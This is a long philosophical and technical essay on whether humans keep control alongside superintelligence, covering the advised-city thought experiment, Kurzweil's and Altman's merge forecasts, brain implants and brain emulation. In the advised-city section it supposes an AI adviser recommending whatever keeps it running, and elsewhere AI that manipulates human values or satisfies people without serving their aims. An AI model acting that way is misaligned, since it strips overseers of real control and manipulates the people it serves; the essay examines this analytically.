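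| Isolation | Humans and the AI systems have little or no contact | Unattractive to many, since it cuts people off from progress elsewhere | Authority, in part: humans may run their own affairs |
| Inferiority | Both share a world, with humans as inferiors | Perhaps unworkable, and a threat to the significance of human lives | None for certain, though it suggests that humans lack authority |
| Integration | Humans become superintelligent themselves | Much preferable to inferiority | Who counts as "we": the superintelligent systems, or some of them, are people |

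All four are outcomes, so none of them shows who chose to begin the process or who directed it. People could reach any of them by vote, by accident or under compulsion.

Isolation from AI systems would not by itself guarantee human control. Chalmers suggests that humans might live in a virtual world of their own, but something has to run the computers. If the AI systems run them, the humans are in the position of the neglected colony. It is also unclear whether a person who wanted to leave that world could do so.

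A slower, less intelligent mind could in principle have final authority over a faster, more intelligent one, if the faster one accepted the arrangement. Chalmers suspects that sharing a world might not work because AI systems would function so much faster than people. He allows that people's inferior position might be more attractive if the AI systems valued human happiness above all else, but that would improve people's welfare without giving them any more say.

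If only some people integrate with machines, the rest end up in the place of inferiority, below the enhanced people. Chalmers expects that people who wanted to keep up would eventually have to give up their biological brains, perhaps through gradual uploading. Someone who regards an upload as a copy of a dead person would call that outcome extinction. The line between integration and extinction, the best and worst of the four places, therefore depends partly on who counts as "we".

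### The advised city

Suppose a city's residents can vote on everything, from the budget to the bus timetable. Before each vote, a machine adviser publishes a recommendation that is nearly always right, and the residents always follow it. Do the residents govern the city?

The fact that they always follow it proves little. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 recommendations are right, and that the residents spot nine out of ten bad recommendations and wrongly reject only one in ten good ones. If they acted on their own judgement, they would avoid 9 mistakes and make 99 new ones. Even residents this capable would do better to follow the adviser every time, unless accepting bad advice was typically more than eleven times as harmful as rejecting good advice.

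The case for saying that the residents govern starts from consent. Nobody forces them to agree, and they could refuse at the next vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea, but it isn't arbitrary, because he answers to her for how he uses it. The residents have arguably done something similar with their adviser. If it recommends what they would choose, because they would choose it, they also have effective freedom in Sen's sense. Similarly, few people would say that pilots stop flying the plane when they defer by default to a collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies.

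Andrea knows what she told Bob to do and would notice if he disobeyed, and pilots can override the system and fly without it. But suppose that after a few decades of following advice, the residents can no longer judge it or run the city on their own. Their right to refuse would then give them much less control, because they couldn't tell when to use it and couldn't manage for long without the advice.

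John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), imagined a good despot of superhuman mental activity managing the affairs of a "mentally passive people". He thought absolute power implied this passivity. Elsewhere he compared people who never join in any common undertaking to a flock of sheep. The adviser has no formal power, so Mill's argument doesn't apply directly.

Danaher's argument in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* applies even to AI that only issues recommendations. He distinguishes moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who receive well-being without setting their own moral goals. People are both, but Danaher fears that relying on machines will make them act less as agents and more as patients, because agency may weaken without use. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer would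 probably depend on how much people still decided elsewhere in their lives.

Whether the residents would reject bad advice is a better test of their control than the voting record. Suppose the adviser began to recommend whatever kept it in operation. If the residents would approve that as usual, then the adviser already decides what happens in the city, even if it never gives such advice. A long run of good results can't rule this out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that reliably told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The adviser's recommendations could likewise be based on something that has only happened to coincide with the residents' aims so far.

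The meaning of "right" is also unclear. Whether a bridge will hold is a matter of fact, but whether to build a clinic or a concert hall depends partly on what the residents want. In a variation on the cake example, Bailey wrongly believes that Alex would choose tiramisu and makes that, and Alex enjoys it at least as much as cake. Alex's welfare has gone up, but Alex's choice had no effect. An adviser that was right only about what would make residents happiest would treat them as Bailey treats Alex. Chalmers warns of something worse, an AI that ensures human values are fulfilled by changing them, and an adviser that did this would have a perfect record.

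So the answer depends on what the residents could still do. The city could test this by slipping a harmful recommendation into the adviser's list, or by switching the adviser off for a month. If the residents rejected the recommendation and managed without the adviser, they would be governing with expert help, as ministers do. They wouldn't need to check every bus timetable, only decisions where a mistake would be very damaging or permanent, including any change to the adviser itself. If they failed both tests, they would still have legal authority, and might be healthy, rich and content, but they would have lost control of the city. If a company could alter the adviser's aims without the residents noticing, that company would control the city.

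The argument from consent also weakens with time. The residents who voted to install the adviser knew how to run a city without it. Their children inherit the right to vote it out, but they may never have learned enough to use that right.

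## Integration: humans become part of the superhuman intelligence

In the integration scenario, people would themselves have the abilities of a machine that knows more than humans do, rather than depend on one as the residents of the advised city did. Vinge listed intimate interfaces between humans and computers as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, and Kurzweil built his forecast around humans merging with machines.

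### What counts as integration

People have long used machines to remember and calculate, so the definition has to exclude ordinary tools. It does this mainly by requiring that the machine operate as part of the person's own thinking and that the combination be far more capable than any unaided human.

Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking can extend outside the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up facts such as a museum's address in his notebook, much as other people recall them from memory. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, uses it easily and trusts its entries without checking. A phone may already be part of its owner's mind by that standard. But Otto with his notebook is no cleverer than anyone else, so he fails the second condition.

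Someone who asks a chatbot for a mathematical proof doesn't become part of a superhuman intelligence, even if the chatbot is superhumanly good at proofs, because the skill stays in the chatbot. If the proof would have been just as good without the person, the person wasn't part of the intelligence that found it.

Medical repair restores an ability that most people have. An implant that lets a paralysed man speak is a repair because it brings him closer to ordinary human ability, not beyond it, even if an enhancement would use the same electrodes.

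Integration also differs from replacement, in which machines succeed humans without any living person having joined with them. The roboticist Hans Moravec called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", and a critic in The Nation (2026) claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley expects digital beings to succeed biological humans. A computer copy of a particular person is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the copy is that person.

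### Kurzweil's forecasts of 2005 and 2024

Kurzweil wrote about merging with machines long before 2024, although the *Communications of the ACM* article suggests that he turned to the idea only then. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) described the singularity as the culmination of "the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". It divided the history of the universe into six epochs and named the fifth, in which the singularity begins, after this merger. It also proposed a mechanism, in which billions of nanobots (robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across) would work in the brain's capillaries. By his own account, Kurzweil was already writing in the 1990s about biology and technology growing together.

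A reader who doesn't accept Kurzweil's use of the word "human" could read the book as a story of machines replacing humans. He expected the nonbiological part of human intelligence to become by far the larger one, and by 2100 to be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as unaided human intelligence. He also wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological".

Kurzweil did change where he places the extra intelligence. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, it grows inside the brain. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he described "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", meaning on remote computers that the brain would reach through a link.

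Kurzweil's dates have stayed the same. In 2005 he expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which means conversing so well that nobody can tell them from a person. The 2024 book keeps 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. According to its jacket, a direct connection with AI will enhance human intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. In the introduction, Kurzweil is more careful and writes of millions of times the computational power that biology provides. Computational power and intelligence aren't the same. A phone does arithmetic many millions of times faster than its owner, and nobody thinks the two together are millions of times as intelligent. "A million times as intelligent" also has no agreed meaning on any scale.

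Kurzweil's record on hardware is good, though progress was slower than he predicted. He calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing the second book as when the first appeared. Over 18 years, that is a doubling about every 16 months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time for information technologies at about a year, which would have multiplied computing per dollar by roughly 260,000.

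The forecasts about the brain did much worse. Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of how every region of the human brain works within two decades, and neuroscientists in 2026 are nowhere near it. He thought the software for human-level AI would come largely from studying the brain. If it had, engineers would also have learned from that research how to connect machines to brains. Developers instead built their systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, and learned little about brains. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, his forecast that humans will merge with it in 2045 could therefore be wrong.

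### Merging by relying on AI

The easiest route to integration requires no new device. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that the process had begun a few years earlier, through phones, social media and search engines. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075, but he thought it would be gradual and hard to notice. It might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He still held this view in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted by TechRadar.

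Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so this route has been available for some time. But most of what Altman describes is influence rather than merging. His evidence that the merge had started was that phones direct what people do and feeds determine how they feel. A demanding boss can affect an employee in the same ways without the two merging. Becoming close friends with a chatbot also leaves two separate minds, one of which may be far more capable than the other.

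Altman wanted a merge because he thought two species would fight if both wanted to be dominant and only one could be. He preferred "one team" whose members care about one another. Otherwise, he feared, humans might turn out to be a "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. But a merge prevents conflict only if it produces shared aims, and shared hardware doesn't guarantee that. Humans all have the same kind of brain and still fight wars. And if developers could build AI systems that cared about people, humans and AI would be one team without brain implants.

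People could still come to rely on AI more intimately. An assistant that was always listening and had detailed information about its owner might pass the Otto test within a few years. But it would have to communicate through speech, text and pictures, and the usual argument for implants is that these channels are too slow.

### What implants can read

In a brain-computer interface that reads signals, electrodes pick up the electrical pulses of nearby neurons, software turns the pulses into numbers, and a decoder trained on the user's brain activity estimates what the user is trying to do.

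*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, which appear on a screen.

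He used the system at home, without researchers present, for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He kept a full-time job and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up.

Card and colleagues report that the decoder got more than 99% of words right, but this was in tests where the participant read out prompted sentences, vocalising as best he could, at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute at 96.5% accuracy. At that accuracy, a ten-word sentence comes out entirely right about 70% of the time, if the errors are independent. In everyday use, he marked 53% of his sentences as entirely right as decoded, and he corrected another 13% himself.

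A 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, gives 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation. The man with ALS therefore communicates faster than most people type on a phone, and about a third as fast as people ordinarily talk. Earlier decoders had briefly gone faster, at 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of the same size and 78 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The advance is that his device works day after day in somebody's home.

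Few people have such implants. Another review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (2025), found 15 studies of electrodes inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. Musk's company Neuralink has since become the largest source of new cases. It first operated on 28 January 2024, on a paralysed man named Noland Arbaugh, according to Vance's *LIFE* magazine cover story, *The Merge*. The company had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by November 2026. By then, Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports, US regulators had allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental.

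Neuralink's performance figures come from the company itself. Tesla Mag relays its claim that participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In October 2026 the company announced a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second and said that most able-bodied people do worse. A Kannada-language report by ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison. The man with ALS reached 2.90 bits per second with a cursor, using electrodes that surgeons had placed for speech.

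Arbaugh's implant reads the movements he intends to make and sends them to a computer. Any chatbot he uses runs elsewhere and answers on a screen, as it does for everyone else, so Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" is too strong. The speech implant likewise reads commands on their way to the muscles. Both devices do the work of a hand or mouth without adding to the thinking that precedes movement or speech.

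### Writing signals is harder

Integration also requires sending signals into the brain. Electrodes can stimulate neurons as well as record from them, and doctors have used this for decades. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve. In a 2021 experiment by Flesher and colleagues, a paralysed man steered a robotic arm while electrodes in his brain gave him sensations of touch from the robot's hand. With these sensations, his typical time for picking up and moving an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. In the same year, Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman could recognise some letters when 96 electrodes stimulated her visual cortex.

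All three devices produce crude sensations. Engineers know roughly where to stimulate because the brain lays out the skin, the visual field and the range of pitches in orderly maps. Nobody has a map like that for knowing Portuguese, and the neural pattern probably differs between speakers.

The closest anyone has come to enhancing thought is an experiment that Hampson and colleagues published in 2018. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. From the recordings they computed the pattern that went with successful remembering in each patient, then played it back through the electrodes as the patient tried to remember something new. Recall improved by about a third. The stimulation strengthened memories that the patients were already forming, but it didn't add knowledge from outside.

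### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, argues that a faster connection to machines mostly wouldn't make people more capable. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. A good typist at 120 words a minute types ten characters a second, or about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order of magnitude in people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded, memorise packs of cards or play video games professionally. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

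With five characters to a word, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second:

| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Neuralink's fastest typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Decoded speech in everyday use (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

Cursor scores in bits per second depend instead on how many targets are on the screen and how fast the user hits them. With about 1,000 targets, each correct click counts for 10 bits, so Neuralink's record corresponds to a little more than one correct click a second.

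On this evidence, implants are still slower than healthy people's speech and about as fast as healthy people's hands. If Zheng and Meister are right, implants will not get far ahead of either, because thinking is the slow part. The two neuroscientists predicted that Musk would communicate with his computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

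Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body, such as the constant small corrections that keep a person upright. The estimate also depends on how information is counted. In a 2019 study of 17 languages, Coupé and colleagues estimated about 39 bits per second for speech, partly because they allowed for less of the context that makes words predictable.

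Neither point shows that people could think faster through a cable. Balance isn't what people want from a merger with AI, and 39 bits per second is still very slow for a computer. A better reply is that the limit applies to what a person deliberately says or does, not to signals between parts of the brain. The left and right halves exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres without putting them into words. A machine that worked as an additional brain region, as Kurzweil's virtual neurons are supposed to, might be able to exchange signals with the rest of the brain in the same way.

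### Getting enough channels into the brain

Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, and that number would have to double nearly 18 times to reach the 200 million channels of such a link. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, 18 doublings would take until about 2150. If the number doubled every year, as Kurzweil expected of information technologies in general, it would get there by 2044, almost exactly his date. So his forecast requires brain interfaces to start improving as fast as he thought computers did. They haven't so far, though the field has much more money than it used to. A useful link might need far fewer channels than the brain has between its halves, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

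More channels usually mean more wires and more surgery, which healthy people are unlikely to accept. Several companies are trying to avoid this. Synchron puts its electrodes inside blood vessels. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and which shares a name with his essay, wants to keep hardware out of brain tissue. It announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from investors. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), it plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and exchange information with them by ultrasound. The company says it thinks "in decades rather than years".

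There is some basis for this. Ultrasound can detect the small changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. Two of the founders, Mikhail Shapiro and Sumner Norman, took part in experiments in which a computer used these changes to work out which of up to eight directions a monkey was planning to move in. But the researchers had to open the skull because bone distorts the sound. Blood flow also lags behind the activity of neurons by a second or more. The molecules might avoid this delay by responding to neurons directly, but getting them into human neurons would be another medical challenge, probably involving gene therapy.

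OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the goal as linking biological and artificial intelligence to increase "human ability, agency, and experience", and mentions no working device. OpenAI expects AI to make up for weak signals by interpreting the user's intent. Language models already do this in speech implants, where the user can see the words and correct them. With vaguer thoughts, it would be harder to tell the user's intention from the software's guess, and so to tell which of them controls the merged system.

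Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid surgery by reaching the brain through the bloodstream. They would have to be small enough to pass through capillaries, which are about as wide as a red blood cell. They would also have to find their places, get power, detect and trigger individual neurons, and exchange data with computers outside the head, all without provoking the immune system or blocking a vessel. Heat is another problem. Ten billion robots using only a billionth of a watt each would give off ten watts in total, about half as much as the brain itself.

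Nobody has built anything like Kurzweil's nanobots. Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT came closest in 2025, with electronic devices about the size of a cell. The researchers attached the devices to immune cells and injected them into mice, and the immune cells carried them to an inflamed part of the brain. The devices stimulated nearby neurons when the researchers shone infrared light through the skull. This shows that tiny electronics can reach the brain without surgery. But the devices don't record neurons or communicate with a computer, and they went to inflamed tissue because that is where the immune cells go. Kurzweil's nanobots would also depend on nanotechnology that can make almost any physical product, which he had expected by the 2020s.

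### Scanning a brain and running it

Whole brain emulation would not need a link between brain and computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain, turn the scan into a working model, and run it on a computer. The emulated person could think faster on faster hardware, or add new parts to their mind.

Scanning is the step that has advanced most. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use AI to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. In 1986 this kind of work produced a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 a large collaboration finished one for an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex followed in 2025, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections.

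A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. In 2024, a team at Harvard and Google published images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which take up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times that volume, so at the same resolution its images would fill over a billion one-terabyte drives. That is an enormous amount of data, but collecting and storing it is not an absurd idea if storage keeps getting cheaper and microscopes get much faster.

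Modelling is less advanced, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, how it changes with learning, or what the many chemicals that spread through the brain are doing. The worm's diagram is forty years old, and no model yet reproduces everything the worm does. But in 2024 Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the fly's diagram the same very simple rule for firing, and the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting food and starting to eat. So wiring alone accounts for some behaviour, though probably for much less of what makes one fly, or one person, different from another.

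Computing power may be the smallest of the three problems. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex of about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. But they built the model from measurements of many mice, so at best it behaves like a generic mouse cortex. An emulation has to behave like one particular brain.

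Even a perfect emulation might not make a person part of the machine intelligence. The methods behind these maps work only on dead tissue, so the original person would be dead before the program started, and would have joined the machines only if the program is that person. Chalmers's gradual uploading is meant to avoid this problem by replacing a living brain bit by bit. It would require devices that can reach each neuron in a conscious person, learn exactly how it behaves and take over its function, which means solving most of the problems of both nanobots and emulation.

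## Whether merging would keep people in control

Many people who want to merge with machines see it mainly as a way to stay in control of the future. They rarely spell the argument out, but most versions come to something like this:

1. Machines far more intelligent than any human will exist.
2. People who stay separate from these machines will lose their influence over what happens.
3. People who join with them will share their power.
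4. Someone who joins will still be the same person afterwards, and the combination will act on her aims.
5. People can therefore keep their agency by merging.

Most people who debate merging grant that the machines will exist, so the disagreement is about the other premises.

### Vinge's hope and Musk's plan

Vinge admitted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he had hoped to find clearly safer approaches in intelligence amplification, because it would let people take part in what happened. In the best future he could imagine, humans became their own successors, and knowing their roots would soften whatever injustice remained. He thought amplification had already begun, since someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, and he wanted decision-support programs that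 users could guide as well as get information from.

After reviewing his proposals, Vinge was no longer sure they were safer. A reviewer had pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has also left humans with a deadly attitude to competition, and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He still recommended the research because it might give people more options.

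Musk has been more confident. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 article that draws on interviews with him, gives his reason for founding Neuralink. He expected AI to far surpass humans and leave them useless, or like house cats, unless they merged with it. He thought AI was more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them. With a fast enough link, AI "would be you". It would relate to the thinking part of the brain as that part relates to the limbic system, which is involved in hunger and fear.

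He also worried about a few people controlling AI. He imagined billions of people, each joined to an AI, deciding the future together, so that nobody could overpower the rest. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he called this "a sort of democratization of intelligence", in which governments and large corporations would hold no monopoly.

### Would people outside lose their influence?

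Musk points to gorillas and chimpanzees, which now live in small areas of the Earth after humans became cleverer than them. But gorillas didn't build humans or have any say in what humans want, whereas engineers have some say in what AI systems aim at. People with ordinary brains could keep their influence if those systems deferred to them.

Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines. He may be right, but the same argument applies to a machine inside somebody's mind, because a machine that must wait for approval from the person it has merged with is as restrained as a separate machine that waits for orders.

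This is awkward for defenders of merging. As with Altman's "one team", AI that reliably followed people's aims would make merging unnecessary, and merging with any other kind would connect a brain to unreliable AI. Defenders could answer that the connection would itself help, and an AI that read someone's wishes directly from her brain probably would misunderstand her less often. But it could still understand her wishes without trying to fulfil them, as a con man does with his victims.

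### Is it still the same person?

Chalmers argues that a person could survive having their brain gradually replaced with silicon circuits. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months, Dave has no biological brain left.

Dave's consciousness might vanish at some step, fade, or remain. If it vanished, the surgeons could repeat the procedure in ever smaller steps until a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, Dave might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that sunsets were as red as ever, because the circuits would make him behave exactly as before. Chalmers thinks it implausible that anyone could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that Dave's consciousness would remain.

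His argument about identity works similarly. Dave after one month is surely still Dave, and Dave after two months is the same person as Dave after one. If every step preserves him, the being at the end is Dave too. Anyone who denies this must say that one of the steps killed him. If the steps are small enough, that means losing a single neuron killed him, but people lose neurons in everyday life without dying.

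Critics can compare this to removing grains from a heap of sand, where no single grain seems to make the difference but eventually there is no heap. Survival might also come in degrees, in which case Dave would die a little each month. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so the critics need to explain why that isn't a slow death too.

Chalmers finds copying more puzzling. If a machine scans Dave without harming him and somebody runs a program from the scan, the biological Dave will naturally keep his house and friends, and the program will seem like a copy. It is hard to see why the program would have been Dave if the scan had killed him. Chalmers leans towards thinking people could survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to undergo one. He would happily choose gradual replacement over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

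The philosopher Susan Schneider is much more doubtful. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that nobody yet knows whether silicon can support consciousness, or whether engineers could build chips that do exactly what neurons do. She suggests finding out by replacing small parts of people's brains and checking whether any experience goes missing. The test could expose a bad chip, but it couldn't settle the dispute with Chalmers, because a patient whose chip did exactly what the neurons had done would report no loss whether or not any experience had gone missing.

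Schneider also questions whether a person would survive enhancement, a doubt more damaging to the case for merging. Many people who expect to survive a merger think a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in another material. But enhancement changes the pattern, and it is unclear how much can change before the original person is gone. Chalmers's argument about Dave doesn't resolve this, because it covers circuits that change nothing about how he thinks, and after 100 months he is no cleverer than before. To become superhumanly intelligent, he would need circuits that work differently from the tissue they replace.

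Defenders of merging can answer that people already survive big changes, since a woman of forty is the same person as the six-year-old she once was. But she doesn't act on the aims she had at six, so a person may survive while her aims don't. Vinge thought that a mind living indefinitely would have to keep growing, and he wondered "what fellow-feeling" it could then have with its original self. Some people might accept this as they accept growing up, but merging would still be a poor way to make the future follow anyone's present wishes.

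### Does the slow part still decide anything?

Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, asked Musk whether machines would still think far faster than people who had a good link to them. Musk conceded that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem, but called increasing it "directionally correct".

The machine part of a merged person could think far faster than the biological part. Vinge imagined a machine mind that ran a million times faster than its human masters. Ten seconds for a human would be like nearly four months for such a mind. The machine part would therefore make nearly all the decisions unless it waited for the biological part each time, and waiting would leave the merged person hardly faster than anyone else.

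Musk's comparison with the limbic system suggests a good reply, which is that the slow human part could choose the goals and the fast machine part could work out how to reach them. Hunger is crude compared with planning, yet people do a lot of planning to eat. Setting a direction takes very little information. Even at Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second, a person could pick one plan out of 1,024 every second.

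But the machine part would draw up the list of plans, which would give it a lot of influence over the choice. The thinking part of the brain also gets around the drives of the older parts fairly often. People use contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy a drive without achieving what it evolved for. A superhuman layer could do the same with a person's conscious aims, leaving her satisfied without doing what she wanted.

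Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports eight large "freestyle" events between 2005 and 2008, in which players could use computers however they liked. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's account of a 2005 tournament in which two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong human player.

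The advantage of pairing a person with a chess computer didn't last. Chow (2010) observed in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking". *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a person checking a computer's moves could beat any computer for only 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue. Chess programs now play at about 3600 Elo, according to ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, and no human has reached 2900, though ratings of people and programs aren't strictly comparable.

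Even the successful teams owed little to ordinary chess skill. Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities* describes Krakowski, Luger and Raisch's study of 3,281 chess competitions. They found that skill at playing with a computer was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at playing without one. But chess has a fixed aim, so this history only shows people losing their part in choosing how to achieve it.

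Researchers have tested human-AI teams on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

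The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a loss of 0.54. In one of the experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55% accuracy, while the AI scored 73% and the team 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A superintelligence would be better than people at practically everything, so a person merged with one would probably do worse than the superintelligence alone, as happened with the hotel reviews.

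Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Results varied a lot between experiments, and AI agents did most of the reviewing, with only limited human checks. Still, the pattern is the same as in 2024.

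Some recent teams of people and AIs have done better than AI alone. *Human-AI Complementarity (2025)* describes a system that sent people only the cases the AI was unsure about, and showed them evidence without the AI's verdict. Accuracy rose to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)*, teams answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI available to them. But the people in these teams mostly contributed by choosing between the AIs' answers, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both that the AIs had offered.

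People contributed more in the scientific case studies in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). In one, an expert used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through nuclear fusion fuel. *Position (2026)* notes that he had to adjust the physical conditions by hand and watch for premature confidence. Several of Bubeck's co-authors worked at OpenAI. Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so the human share of the work may be shrinking, as it did in chess.

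These experiments measure accuracy, not control. A team can only score worse than its AI if the person changes some of the AI's answers, so the people judging hotel reviews did have influence, but it made the results worse. Someone in a merged mind could likewise keep her influence and perform worse because of it. She would then be at a disadvantage against separate AI systems and against merged people who let the machine part decide. Merging was supposed to give her both power and influence over decisions, but she might have to give up one to keep the other.

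Tong (2026) argues in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that lasting gains come when AI works as an internal part of a person's thinking. Perhaps a merged person would sense when to trust her machine part, much as people can usually tell a clear memory from a vague one. Nobody has tested this, because no one has such a mind. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that language models make too many confident mistakes to deserve the unchecked trust that Otto has in his notebook. If a person has to stop checking the machine before it can become part of her, she gives up one of her main ways of controlling it.

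### Who owns the machine part?

Kurzweil wants to put the extra neurons in the cloud, and Musk's plan also connects the brain to an AI there. The practical reason is that the brain runs on about 20 watts and can't safely get much hotter, while the most capable AI models run in data centres. Somebody else would therefore probably own the computers that did much of a merged person's thinking.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would keep control and who could merge, and expects the rich to keep everyone else out. That may not happen, since companies have become very rich by selling phones to almost everyone. But subscribers would depend on the provider, which could raise the price, go bankrupt, or change the AI in an update. If an update made them like the company's products a little more, they would probably think they had changed their own minds. Wait But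 Why raises the same worry about hackers, who might change how someone votes without that person noticing.

Patients have already faced a milder form of this problem. In 2023, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues described a woman with severe epilepsy whose brain implant warned her of coming seizures. She felt that it had become part of her and wanted to keep it, but she had to have it removed when the manufacturer ran out of money.

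Law and engineering could do a good deal to limit the company's control. A law could make the user the owner of the implant, let her switch providers, and ban updates without her consent. Cheaper chips might eventually let her run the machine part of her mind at home. But her consent to an update means less if she has to judge it with the part the company has already programmed. And she isn't free just because the company has so far left her alone, as republican philosophers argue about a slave with a kind master.

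### Too late to join, or unable to refuse

Musk's plan requires a link between brains and AI to arrive before superintelligence or soon after, according to his view as reported by Inverse. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be able to use one within eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. As of late 2026, Neuralink's implant is still an experimental device for patients.

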